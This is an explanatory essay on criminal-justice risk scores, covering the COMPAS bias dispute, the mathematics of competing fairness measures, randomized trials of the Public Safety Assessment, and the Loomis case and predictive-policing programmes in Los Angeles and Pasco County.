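Most people who enter the jail in Broward County, Florida, answer a COMPAS questionnaire. The software produces a score from 1 to 10, which the county uses mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Scores up to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 or more as high. Most of the 137 questionnaire items play no part in the risk score, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*. (Equivant, which makes COMPAS, was called Northpointe at the time of the dispute.)

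ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a news investigation from May 2016, concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explains the method. The reporters matched scores from 2013 and 2014 with court and jail records, treated a medium or high score as a flag, and checked who was arrested again within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
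|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized COMPAS's errors. Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among people who were arrested again, it had given white defendants a low score far more often than Black defendants.

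In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant rejected the finding of racial bias. It argued mainly that a flag meant about the same likelihood of a new arrest for both groups. ProPublica's own figures support this, since 63 percent of flagged Black defendants and 59 percent of flagged white defendants had a new arrest. The gap was a little wider among defendants with low scores, at 35 percent for Black defendants and 29 percent for white defendants.

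Raising the threshold, which some critics thought ProPublica had set too low, widened the gap. When the reporters counted only high scores as flags, COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants three times as often as white defendants.

### Why both sides' figures can be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected. For any group with base rate p,

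false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

The formula follows from the definitions. The share of the group that the tool correctly flags is p × (1 − miss rate). Multiplying that share by (1 − precision) / precision, the number of false flags per correct flag, gives the share of the group that it wrongly flags. Dividing the result by 1 − p, the share of people with no new arrest, gives the false positive rate.

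Suppose a tool has a precision of 60 percent and a miss rate of 40 percent in two groups of 1,000 people, but the groups have different base rates:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| False flags | 200 | 120 |
| People with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The tool is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of future arrests, but someone who will not be arrested is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. No adjustment to the software can make all three measures equal while the groups' arrest rates differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly.

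The same calculation explains most of the gap in Broward County. For all defendants together, COMPAS had a precision of 61.4 percent and a miss rate of 37.4 percent. If both figures had been the same for each group, the false positive rates would have been about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. The actual rates were 45 and 23 percent.

A court could still decide which measure to equalize. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept precision equal for both groups and lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to match the rate for white defendants, its miss rate for Black defendants would rise from 28 to about 70 percent. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let precision differ, for instance by using a different threshold for each group.

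Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who will have the predicted event get the same average score in both groups.
- People who won't have it get the same average score in both groups.

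A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those conditions nearly holds.

If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Suppose people who will have a new arrest get an average score of 60 percent, and everyone else averages 40 percent. In a group with a base rate of 50 percent, the overall average is 50 percent, which matches its base rate. In a group with a base rate of 30 percent, the overall average is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40, or 46 percent, so the score overstates that group's risk by 16 percentage points.

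### Equal error rates

The best argument for equalizing errors is that people who would have stayed out of trouble do not deserve a higher chance of jail than similar people of another race. Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates can lead to unequal punishment. Suppose a court jails everyone who is flagged for ten months and jails no one else. Among defendants who would not have been arrested again, the Broward error rates would then put Black defendants in jail for an average of 2.1 months longer than white defendants.

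The argument depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to an offer of help, a miss may do more harm than a false positive. White defendants in Broward County would then lose out, because COMPAS missed almost half of those who were arrested again.

The main difficulty is that equal error rates usually require different risk thresholds for different groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) estimates each Broward County defendant's risk of a new arrest for violence. It assumes that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, so a court would detain anyone whose risk is at least 25 percent. To equalize false positive rates with the least overall harm, the court would instead need thresholds of about 31 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. (One sentence in the paper reverses these two numbers, but the discussion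 after it only makes sense in this order.) The court would then jail a white defendant with a 20 percent risk and release a Black defendant with a 30 percent risk. The paper argues that this could hurt both groups, because most victims of violence know their attacker, so the people harmed by the lenient threshold would mostly live in Black communities.

Making a tool worse can also equalize its false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel gradually removed information that distinguished high-risk from low-risk Black defendants. False positive rates for Black and white defendants became equal only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than chance.

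Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), goes further and calls the demand for equal errors incoherent, because nobody knows the outcomes at the time of the prediction. That seems too strong, since a court can later review a year of decisions, see which group bore more of the mistakes and change its policy.

### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel generally prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply the same threshold to everyone. Two people with the same risk then get the same treatment, whatever their race. If the estimates are right, a court using any other rule could switch to this one and detain fewer people without increasing crime. On this view, a gap in false positive rates mainly shows that more people in one group are above the threshold, some of whom will inevitably turn out to be harmless.

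Calibration alone doesn't make this approach fair. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's example, a bank scores loan applicants only by where they live. If Black and white residents of each area default equally often, the score is calibrated, but the bank can use it to refuse reliable Black applicants who live in areas with many defaults. Calibration doesn't guarantee equal precision either, because the average score above the threshold may be higher in one group than in the other. When *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) applied a threshold to risk estimates based on COMPAS scores, precision was 66 percent for white defendants and 68 percent for Black defendants.

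Accurate estimates may also require information that many people would rather exclude, such as a person's sex. Women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a judge who treats a given score the same for both sexes will be too harsh on women. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men for this reason.

Race can matter in the same way. Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, recalls that police there arrested Black men "all the time for trivial things" but hardly ever arrested white men. Three past arrests were therefore much weaker evidence of risk for a Black man than for a white man. A tool that ignores race would treat the two men as equally risky, and so overstate the Black man's risk. Including race could correct this, but US law treats government decisions based on race as presumptively suspect.

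### What an arrest measures

The most serious problem with a single threshold is that the tools mostly predict arrests, while the public cares about crimes. In 2017, US police cleared only about 46 percent of violent offences and 18 percent of property offences by arrest, according to FBI figures that Mayson cites. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it much more often.

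Suppose 40 percent of the people in each of two groups will commit a crime. Police arrest three-quarters of the offenders in one group and half in the other, so the arrest rates are 30 and 20 percent. A tool trained on arrests, with group membership as its only input, will score everyone in the first group at 30 percent and everyone in the second at 20 percent. With a threshold of 25 percent, it flags the whole first group and nobody in the second, although both groups offend at the same rate. Auditors would still find the tool perfectly calibrated, because they would check it against the same arrest records.

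ProPublica's figures have this weakness too. Chouldechova points out that some of the people counted as harmless may have reoffended without getting caught. If police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, the true error rates could differ from the published ones in either direction.

One remedy is to predict violent crime, which police records measure better. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite research in which the racial make-up of arrests for violence matched victims' reports of their attackers' race. Predicting violence may reduce the distortion without removing the gap in arrest rates. In Broward County, 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. Violence is also rarer and therefore harder to predict. Only 20 percent of the people whom COMPAS flagged for violence went on to have a violent arrest, and Pennsylvania's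 sentencing commission decided that it couldn't predict violence accurately enough to give judges the scores.

A gap in arrest rates can also reflect a real difference in offending, which Mayson attributes to segregation and poverty rather than to any innate tendency. She compares prediction to a mirror because it projects past inequality into the future, whether that inequality arose in policing or in people's lives. If arrests misrepresent the crime that matters by an unknown amount, she thinks the state should stop using them to justify coercion. If the data are sound, she would keep the predictions but respond with support rather than restraint wherever possible.

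She explains why a technical fix can't settle the matter, but judges still have to decide whom to release, and some people will hurt someone even if they get support. READI Chicago, which offered men at high risk a job and therapy, didn't clearly reduce serious violence overall. So the case for support is stronger for people a court could safely release anyway than for those it would otherwise detain.

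In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that fairness need not make predictions worse, and that accuracy is the wrong standard when it means agreement with biased arrest records. They also report that models like COMPAS amplify the racial bias in their training data. They are right that a tool could agree less with arrest records and still predict crime better. But as they acknowledge, no reliable data show who commits crimes, so it is also hard to prove that a particular correction has improved the predictions.

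### Other systems, and human judges

The two mathematical results apply to any imperfect prediction of harm, whether from a questionnaire or an AI system that reads private messages. A vendor can truthfully advertise a system as fair by one definition even if it is unfair by another, so a buyer needs to see the precision, miss rate and false positive rate for each group.

If a harm is rare in two groups but twice as common in one as in the other, a system with the same precision and miss rate in both will flag harmless people in the higher-rate group about twice as often. When there have been only a few attacks, it may be impossible to tell whether the difference in base rates is real.

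Better prediction would ease the conflict, which disappears when prediction is perfect. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers come closer to holding everyone to a single threshold. But accuracy here means matching the recorded outcome, so the proof doesn't help if the records are biased.

None of this shows that human judgement is fairer. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies equally to people who estimate risk, and judges also rely on criminal records. Mayson expects judges' intuition to be at least as unequal as a score, and harder to inspect.

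*Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* found direct evidence of bias among judges in court records from Miami and Philadelphia. Among defendants whom judges released but had nearly detained, the rearrest rate was 19.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. The rates would have been similar if judges had held both groups to the same standard, so the gap suggests that judges released white defendants at a level of risk that would have kept Black defendants in jail. If police also arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the true difference in standards was even larger. The study didn't compare the judges with COMPAS, however, so it can't show which treats defendants more fairly.

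## Do risk scores improve judges' decisions?

The best-known evidence that risk scores could improve judges' decisions is a simulation of bail decisions in New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past cases and estimated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release before trial. Crime by released defendants could have fallen by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or the city could have jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" mainly meant missed court dates, because New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant wouldn't return to court.

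Court records can't show how detained people would have behaved if released, which is the selective labels problem again. The researchers could get around this because some judges are more lenient than others and cases reach them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour after release is on record, and detains the ten with the highest predicted risk. That leaves 80 released, as many as under the strict judge and from a similar mix of defendants, so the algorithm's decisions can be compared fairly with the strict judge's.

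This method can only test an algorithm that is stricter than the lenient judge. In the headline figures, the algorithm also released people whom judges had detained. The researchers assumed these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, then checked how much the results depended on that assumption.

The simulation also let the algorithm make the final decision. In practice, a judge sees the score and can disregard it, so its effect depends on how judges respond to it.

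### The Dane County trial

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, first applies the same formula everywhere. The formula turns nine facts about the person, none of them race or gender, into a violence flag and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A set of rules called the Decision Making Framework then turns the scores into a recommendation on bail and supervision. Each place writes its own rules, so two counties can recommend different things for people with identical scores.

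Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA in a randomized trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court commissioners, who preside over a defendant's first hearing there, made the decisions. A commissioner can accept a "signature bond", a signed promise to return, or require cash bail. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered each case as it came in. The commissioner received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the number was even. Commissioners always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes told them about the defendant's job, family or past.

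The printout did change decisions. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, give the figures for people with a new-arrest score of 5, the second highest:

| | Signature bond | Cash bail up to $500 | Higher cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner saw the PSA | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Commissioner did not | 58% | 19% | 23% |

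In at least one close case, the score seems to have decided the outcome. The Associated Press (2019) watched a commissioner weigh bail for a man with three pending cases, one of them for a violent fight with his fiancée. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the PSA's recommendation of a signature bond. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), an interim report, found that bail varied less when commissioners had the printout. That could be a benefit in itself if it meant similar people were treated similarly.

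But the changes in bail had no detectable effect on later outcomes. New criminal activity occurred in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without it. Missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

### Why better information might not matter

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the PSA didn't separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates.

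Researchers often measure how well a tool distinguishes higher-risk people from lower-risk people with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the predicted event scored higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. In three counties whose results APPR summarizes, most of the PSA's AUCs were between 0.61 and 0.68, which criminal justice researchers conventionally call fair to good. The tool can still distinguish the extremes. In New Jersey, 9 percent of released people with the lowest new-arrest score faced a new charge before trial, compared with 53 percent of those with the highest.

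The second explanation is that cash bail itself made little difference. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would miss court or commit a new offence after a signature bond but not after cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect score could have helped with only about one person in twenty. Among people with a score of 5, the printout led judges to require cash bail instead of a signature bond for 13 in every 100. If cash bail deterred 5 percent of those 13, it would prevent less than one incident per 100 people, which a trial of this size would be unlikely to detect.

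In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue that courts should estimate outcomes under each possible decision. Some defendants will stay out of trouble whether or not the judge sets cash bail, and some will be rearrested either way. Bail prevents some of the others from offending and makes the rest more likely to offend. Two people with the same risk score can belong to different groups, so a judge who sees only the score can't tell which of them bail would help. The jobs programme in Chicago ran into a similar problem. Estimating outcomes under each decision is sensible, but it is harder than estimating risk because nobody sees the same person under both decisions.

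### The judge, the score or both

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used 1,891 cases from the first year of the Dane County trial to compare decisions made by a judge alone, by a judge with the PSA, and by following the PSA's recommendation alone. They counted it as a mistake to give a signature bond to someone who then misses court or offends, or to impose cash bail on someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. The second kind of mistake can't be observed directly in the records.

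Because defendants were randomly assigned, researchers can still compare the first two. Suppose each half of the trial has 100 defendants. In one half, 57 get a signature bond and behave well, and in the other, 60 do. The two halves should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond, so the half with 57 must have put about three more of them on cash bail, though there is no way to tell which three.

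Evaluating the PSA alone is harder because no court followed it automatically. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains the difficulty with loans. When a bank officer approves a loan that a machine would refuse, the bank can later check whether the borrower repaid. It can't do this when the officer refuses a loan that the machine would approve, because no loan was made. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated a best and a worst case for the PSA. The range was narrow enough to be useful because the PSA's recommendations were usually stricter than the judges' decisions, so most disagreements involved people who had received a signature bond and whose behaviour was on record.

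Seeing the PSA didn't significantly reduce the judge's mistakes. Following its recommendations alone would have put many more people on cash bail unnecessarily, a result that was especially clear for non-white defendants. For violent offences, the recommendations' overall error rate was significantly higher than the judge's.

Which system is better depends partly on how bad each mistake is. When the outcome was a missed court date, the evidence favoured the judge over the PSA alone only if unnecessary cash bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongly granted signature bond. For violent offences, the evidence favoured the judge even if unnecessary bail was only about a third as bad. No weighting in the range the researchers tested favoured the PSA alone. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to decide. It was also harsher than the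 judge, but they tested only one older model and gave it very little information about each case.

These results don't prove that the PSA's formula ranks people badly, because the county's rules set the threshold for recommending cash bail. The recommendation would have been cash bail in 37 percent of the cases without the printout, while judges imposed it in 25 percent. More lenient rules would have produced fewer unnecessary bail decisions from the same scores.

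### Harsher judges in Utah

The same research group ran a trial in four Utah counties, where the PSA was more lenient than the judges. Imai, Shin and colleagues report on 9,855 first arrests. Judges held no hearing at this stage, so they relied on the charges, the officer's sworn account and any criminal history they chose to look up online. They also received the PSA for a random half of defendants.

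When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges ordered it about 20 percent of the time if they hadn't seen the PSA and 28 percent of the time if they had. Overall, the share of people released without cash bail rose from 18 to 24 percent. The published breakdown implies that about 16 percent of defendants were arrested or cited again without the PSA and 17 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

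In Dane County, the overall share of signature bonds stayed at about three-quarters, and the PSA mostly changed who received them. In Utah, the same instrument made judges more lenient, and it seems to have spared some people cash bail without clearly increasing new arrests. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful one thinks cash bail is, and Imai, Shin and colleagues find that the case for showing judges the PSA gets stronger as the assumed harm increases.

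Results from other trials are hard to find. Polk County, Iowa, began testing the PSA in January 2018. *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment* (Griffin, Greiner and colleagues, 2018) described plans to evaluate it there and in Linn County.

### Gains that came with other reforms

Studies that compare a court before and after it adopts the PSA usually look more favourable. Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, studied Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which adopted the tool in 2014 along with other changes in policy. The county relied less on money bail and released more people, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. But the largest change came at the first hearing before a magistrate, which took place before the PSA was calculated, so the scores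 can't have informed those decisions. The researchers suggest that adopting the tool helped change the court's culture. The county had also trained its magistrates and judges in the standards for release.

The PSA was one part of New Jersey's 2017 pretrial overhaul, which almost eliminated money bail. The number of people in jail fell from about 15,000 in 2012 to under 8,000 in 2019, while new arrests and court attendance among released defendants changed little from year to year. This is good evidence that a state can jail far fewer people before trial without an obvious rise in crime. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the score, since the state changed many things at once and the starting figure comes from five years before the reform.

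APPR, which promotes the PSA, acknowledges that most of these studies haven't isolated the tool's effect. A later attempt to replicate an early favourable report from Lucas County, Ohio, also failed. In the new analysis, there were still fewer missed court dates and arrests after the county adopted the PSA, but by then the county was also sending fewer people to jail on minor charges.

### Kentucky and Virginia

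In 2011, Kentucky required its courts to use a pretrial risk assessment. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), as summarized by APPR, found that judges at first released more low-risk people and fewer high-risk people without money bail, which slightly increased releases overall. Within a couple of years the effect had faded, and the release rate was lower than before the law.

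A possible reason is that the law changed what judges had to consider without reducing their fear of blame. A judge may be blamed if a released defendant hurts someone, whereas nobody can prove that a detained defendant would have been harmless. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* offers some support for this. It compares cases in which Kentucky judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they didn't. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent, separately from any effect of the information in the score. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to judges by reducing their liability.

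Researchers disagree about whether Kentucky's tool widened the racial gap. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites evidence that it did, because judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities after accounting for regional trends. Geography may explain part of the disagreement. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes that judges in whiter counties were more likely to follow the tool. If those judges release more people, white defendants across the state benefit most, even if every judge treats both groups alike. Adjusting for regional trends could remove that part of the gap, but it wouldn't explain why individual judges overruled the tool more often for Black defendants.

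Virginia gives judges a risk score at sentencing. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges there sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. They also found that young people would have received longer sentences if judges had followed the tool closely, but they regularly departed from it. Young people often score as high risk because they reoffend more, while many judges regard youth as a reason for mercy. These judges may have understood the prediction but rejected the longer sentence it implied. According to *Ghosting the Machine*, their departures prevented some of the tool's possible harms and some of its possible benefits. Virginia judges also varied widely in how well they understood the scores and whether they used them.

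### Judges who overrule the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied which judges are right to overrule an algorithm. In the large mid-Atlantic city they studied, judges saw a recommendation to release or detain each defendant and often rejected it. A judge might do so because she disagrees about how dangerous someone is, or because she wants to detain more people in general. To separate skill from strictness, they compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. They used the records of more lenient judges to estimate what detained people would have done if released, much as in the New York simulation.

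Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They weren't noticeably stricter, more lenient or more experienced than their colleagues, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overruled the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, and for people with similar records, so they seem to have done better because of how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to race and other demographic factors.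 The less skilled judges also detained more people with out-of-state addresses, although an out-of-state address is a poor predictor of misconduct. After hearing a case in which somebody on release had been arrested for serious violence, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

The result from Angelova and colleagues seems to contradict the Dane County analysis, in which the judge did better than the PSA alone. The studies covered different tools and courts, and they also compared algorithms with judges in different ways. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, while the PSA's recommendations in Dane County were stricter than the judge's decisions. An algorithm can rank defendants better than a judge and still recommend unnecessary bail more often if the county sets the threshold for bail too low.

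### What a human check is worth

Governments often require a person to approve an algorithm's recommendation, expecting that person to catch its mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that this seldom works, because people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. It cites several places where judges often rejected recommendations to release people. The mid-Atlantic results mostly support this view. But when the Dane County judge disagreed with the PSA, the judge was usually more lenient, which avoided many unnecessary bail decisions. The skilled tenth of judges in Angelova and colleagues' study also improved on the algorithm, although a rule that gives every judge the same discretion won't produce that result.

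People can follow a machine's advice too readily, which researchers call automation bias, or dismiss it too readily, which they call algorithm aversion. The court studies suggest that the same person can do both, depending on the defendant, the recommendation and who will take the blame. An AI company or police force that asks staff to approve a system's warnings therefore can't assume either that the staff will catch its mistakes or that they will approve every warning.

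Surveys of judges can't settle whether risk scores change their decisions. In one survey that APPR cites, 79 percent of judges said the PSA "always" or "often" informed their decisions, yet in Dane County its measured effect on decisions was modest. Agreement rates can be just as misleading. Dane County judges who saw the PSA agreed with its recommendation about 76 percent of the time, but judges who hadn't seen it agreed 70 percent of the time.

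Hiding the machine's advice in a random share of cases and comparing the decisions can show whether the advice improves them. For a very rare harm, such as a terrorist attack, this test would never produce enough outcomes to show whether the decisions were better, but it could show fairly quickly whether warnings change reviewers' decisions, and for whom. Reviewers could also be tested on past cases whose outcomes are known.

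Dane County did better than most places because it agreed to a trial when it introduced the PSA. But in January 2020 the county began printing the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) had announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The final results came four years later and showed no effect on crime, court attendance or time in jail.

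## Who can challenge a prediction, and who answers for it?

A trial like the one in Dane County can show whether a score improves a court's decisions on average. It doesn't help a defendant who thinks her own score is wrong, and she may be unable to find out how anyone arrived at it. There are three common reasons for this:

- A company or agency keeps the formula secret.
- The model is too complex for a person to follow, even if its developers publish it.
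- The agency doesn't disclose that it uses a score, or keeps no proper record of what it did with it.

People often call secret formulas, complex models and missing records the "black box" problem, but they need different remedies. A court can order a company to reveal a secret formula, but that would do little for someone scored by a model as complex as the one that predicted Chicago's shooting victims. An expert can test such a model by changing one fact at a time and seeing how the score changes. An agency can also choose a simpler model, which may predict nearly as well. Neither a published formula nor a simple one is much use if the police don't record whom they listed and why.

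### A secret formula in Wisconsin

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included Loomis's scores from COMPAS, the tool in the Broward County fairness dispute. All three scores were high. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor cited them anyway, and the judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

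Loomis argued that he had a constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information. He couldn't check the accuracy of his scores because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret. His lawyers relied on a 1977 case in which a Florida judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on information the defence never saw. Loomis also objected that COMPAS describes groups rather than individuals and takes sex into account.

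The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote that Loomis, unlike the Florida defendant, had seen the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 previous arrests, and he could have challenged any wrong answers.

This deals with only half of the complaint. A defendant who can see the inputs can correct a mistaken arrest count, but he can't question how much weight the formula gives to 12 arrests. The secrecy also hampered the court, because the two sides disagreed about whether COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men, and neither could prove its case. The court still approved the use of sex, reasoning that it makes the scores more accurate.

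The court did set limits. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they can't be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
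- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares people with a national sample, nobody has completed a study of its accuracy in Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- its developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

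A judge who reads these warnings learns to be careful with the score but not how much to discount it. The limits are also hard to apply, because in a case like Loomis's they separate two questions that are almost the same. A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison, but may use it to help assess whether it would be safe to leave that person in the community.

The limits are also hard to enforce. The trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the Supreme Court concluded that he had given them "little or no weight". Any judge could say the same, and a defendant would have no way to disprove it.

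The Wisconsin Department of Corrections probably had the best chance to prevent the problem. When it chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012, it could have refused to buy it without access to the formula, or tested it on Wisconsin offenders first. The state Supreme Court could have insisted on either condition before it let judges use the scores, but it required only a warning.

### Missing records in Los Angeles

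The Los Angeles police's LASER program (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) scored people with a formula simple enough to work out by hand. It began in one police area in 2011 and had spread to 16 of the city's 21 areas by 2018. It aimed to reduce gun violence through extra patrols in certain zones and a list of "Chronic Offenders". People got five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past arrest with a handgun and a violent crime on their record, plus one point for every "quality police contact" in the last two years. Every area was supposed to list its 12 highest scorers and circulate a bulletin about each one, with a photograph, home address and details of any cars.

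*Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, found that many areas weren't following these rules. Of the eight areas the office's staff visited, five took informal suggestions from officers, two ignored the points, and three listed people whose only arrests were for property crime. The database held 637 people, 112 of whom had no points. It gave a detailed breakdown of points for only 255, and 44 percent of those had at most one arrest for violence. The written guidance didn't define a "quality" contact or explain how officers should treat arrests that never led to a conviction.

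Someone who wanted to contest a listing would have had little evidence to use. The database didn't record when the police had added or removed a person. When the inspector general's staff asked for the bulletins on 101 people, 42 were missing. Only four of the eight areas sent letters telling people that the police had singled them out, so many people on the list wouldn't have known to complain. The reviewers found only one complaint that clearly arose from a listing, but the lack of complaints is weak evidence that the programme treated people well.

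The missing records make it hard to say how much harm LASER did. Arrests made up about a third of the updates in the database, but in most cases the reviewers couldn't tell whether an arrest was related to the programme. Nearly 30 percent of the people had no updates, and when officers looked for someone, they usually didn't find them. The inspector general's office concluded that the direct effect on most people was probably limited. But one area's bulletins had included instructions to stop the person pictured or to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so", although under the city attorney's approved wording a listing was no basis for a stop.

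The patrol records were poor too. In 2018, about half of the police time logged in LASER zones came from vehicles that were not in service. Three of the zones contained police buildings, so cars parked there counted as patrols. For PredPol, the burglary and car-crime software, one tracking system recorded officers in the Devonshire area spending 3,877 hours in the predicted boxes that year, while the company's system recorded 901. About three-quarters of the visits to PredPol boxes in January 2019 lasted less than a minute. The city couldn't tell from this data whether either programme reduced crime.

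The Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the department, could have stepped in at any time. It ordered the review in August 2018, seven years into the programme, after civil liberties groups criticised LASER at a public meeting. The US Justice Department had paid about $900,000 towards LASER and could have made proper records a condition of the funding. The inspector general recommended written rules, an end to quotas, limits on how often officers could contact someone, and a way for people to find out they were on the list, appeal and be removed. The department had suspended the list before these recommendations, and Police Magazine (2019) reported in April that the chief planned to scrap it.

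### Pasco County

Chris Nocco became sheriff of Pasco County, north of Tampa, in 2011 and promised to stop crime before it happened. *Targeted*, a Tampa Bay Times investigation (McGrory and Bedi, 2020), describes how his office chose its targets. Software gave people points for every arrest, even if the charges were dropped, and for being a suspect. Their scores rose further if they appeared in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim. Every three months the software produced a pool of names, from which analysts picked 100 "prolific offenders" by hand. In five years the programme targeted almost 1,000 people, and at least one in ten was under 18. The office's manuals included no way for residents to check whether they were on the list, or to appeal.

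Deputies made more than 12,500 checks on these people between September 2015 and 2020. They went to the home of Rio Wojtecki, who was 15, at least 21 times in about four months. His only charges were for stealing motorized bicycles with a friend, and he already had a probation officer. Deputies also questioned people's relatives, friends and employers. If a family wouldn't cooperate, they looked for breaches of local property rules, such as missing house numbers. A former corporal, Royce Rodgers, said his team measured people's grass with a tape measure. One mother got a $2,500 fine for keeping five chickens.

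Some visits ended in arrests. Deputies once saw a teenage target through a window with a friend who was smoking a cigarette. The boys refused to come out and the target's father, Robert Jones, wouldn't make them, so the deputies arrested Jones. They arrested him twice more over the next few months, but no court ever convicted him.

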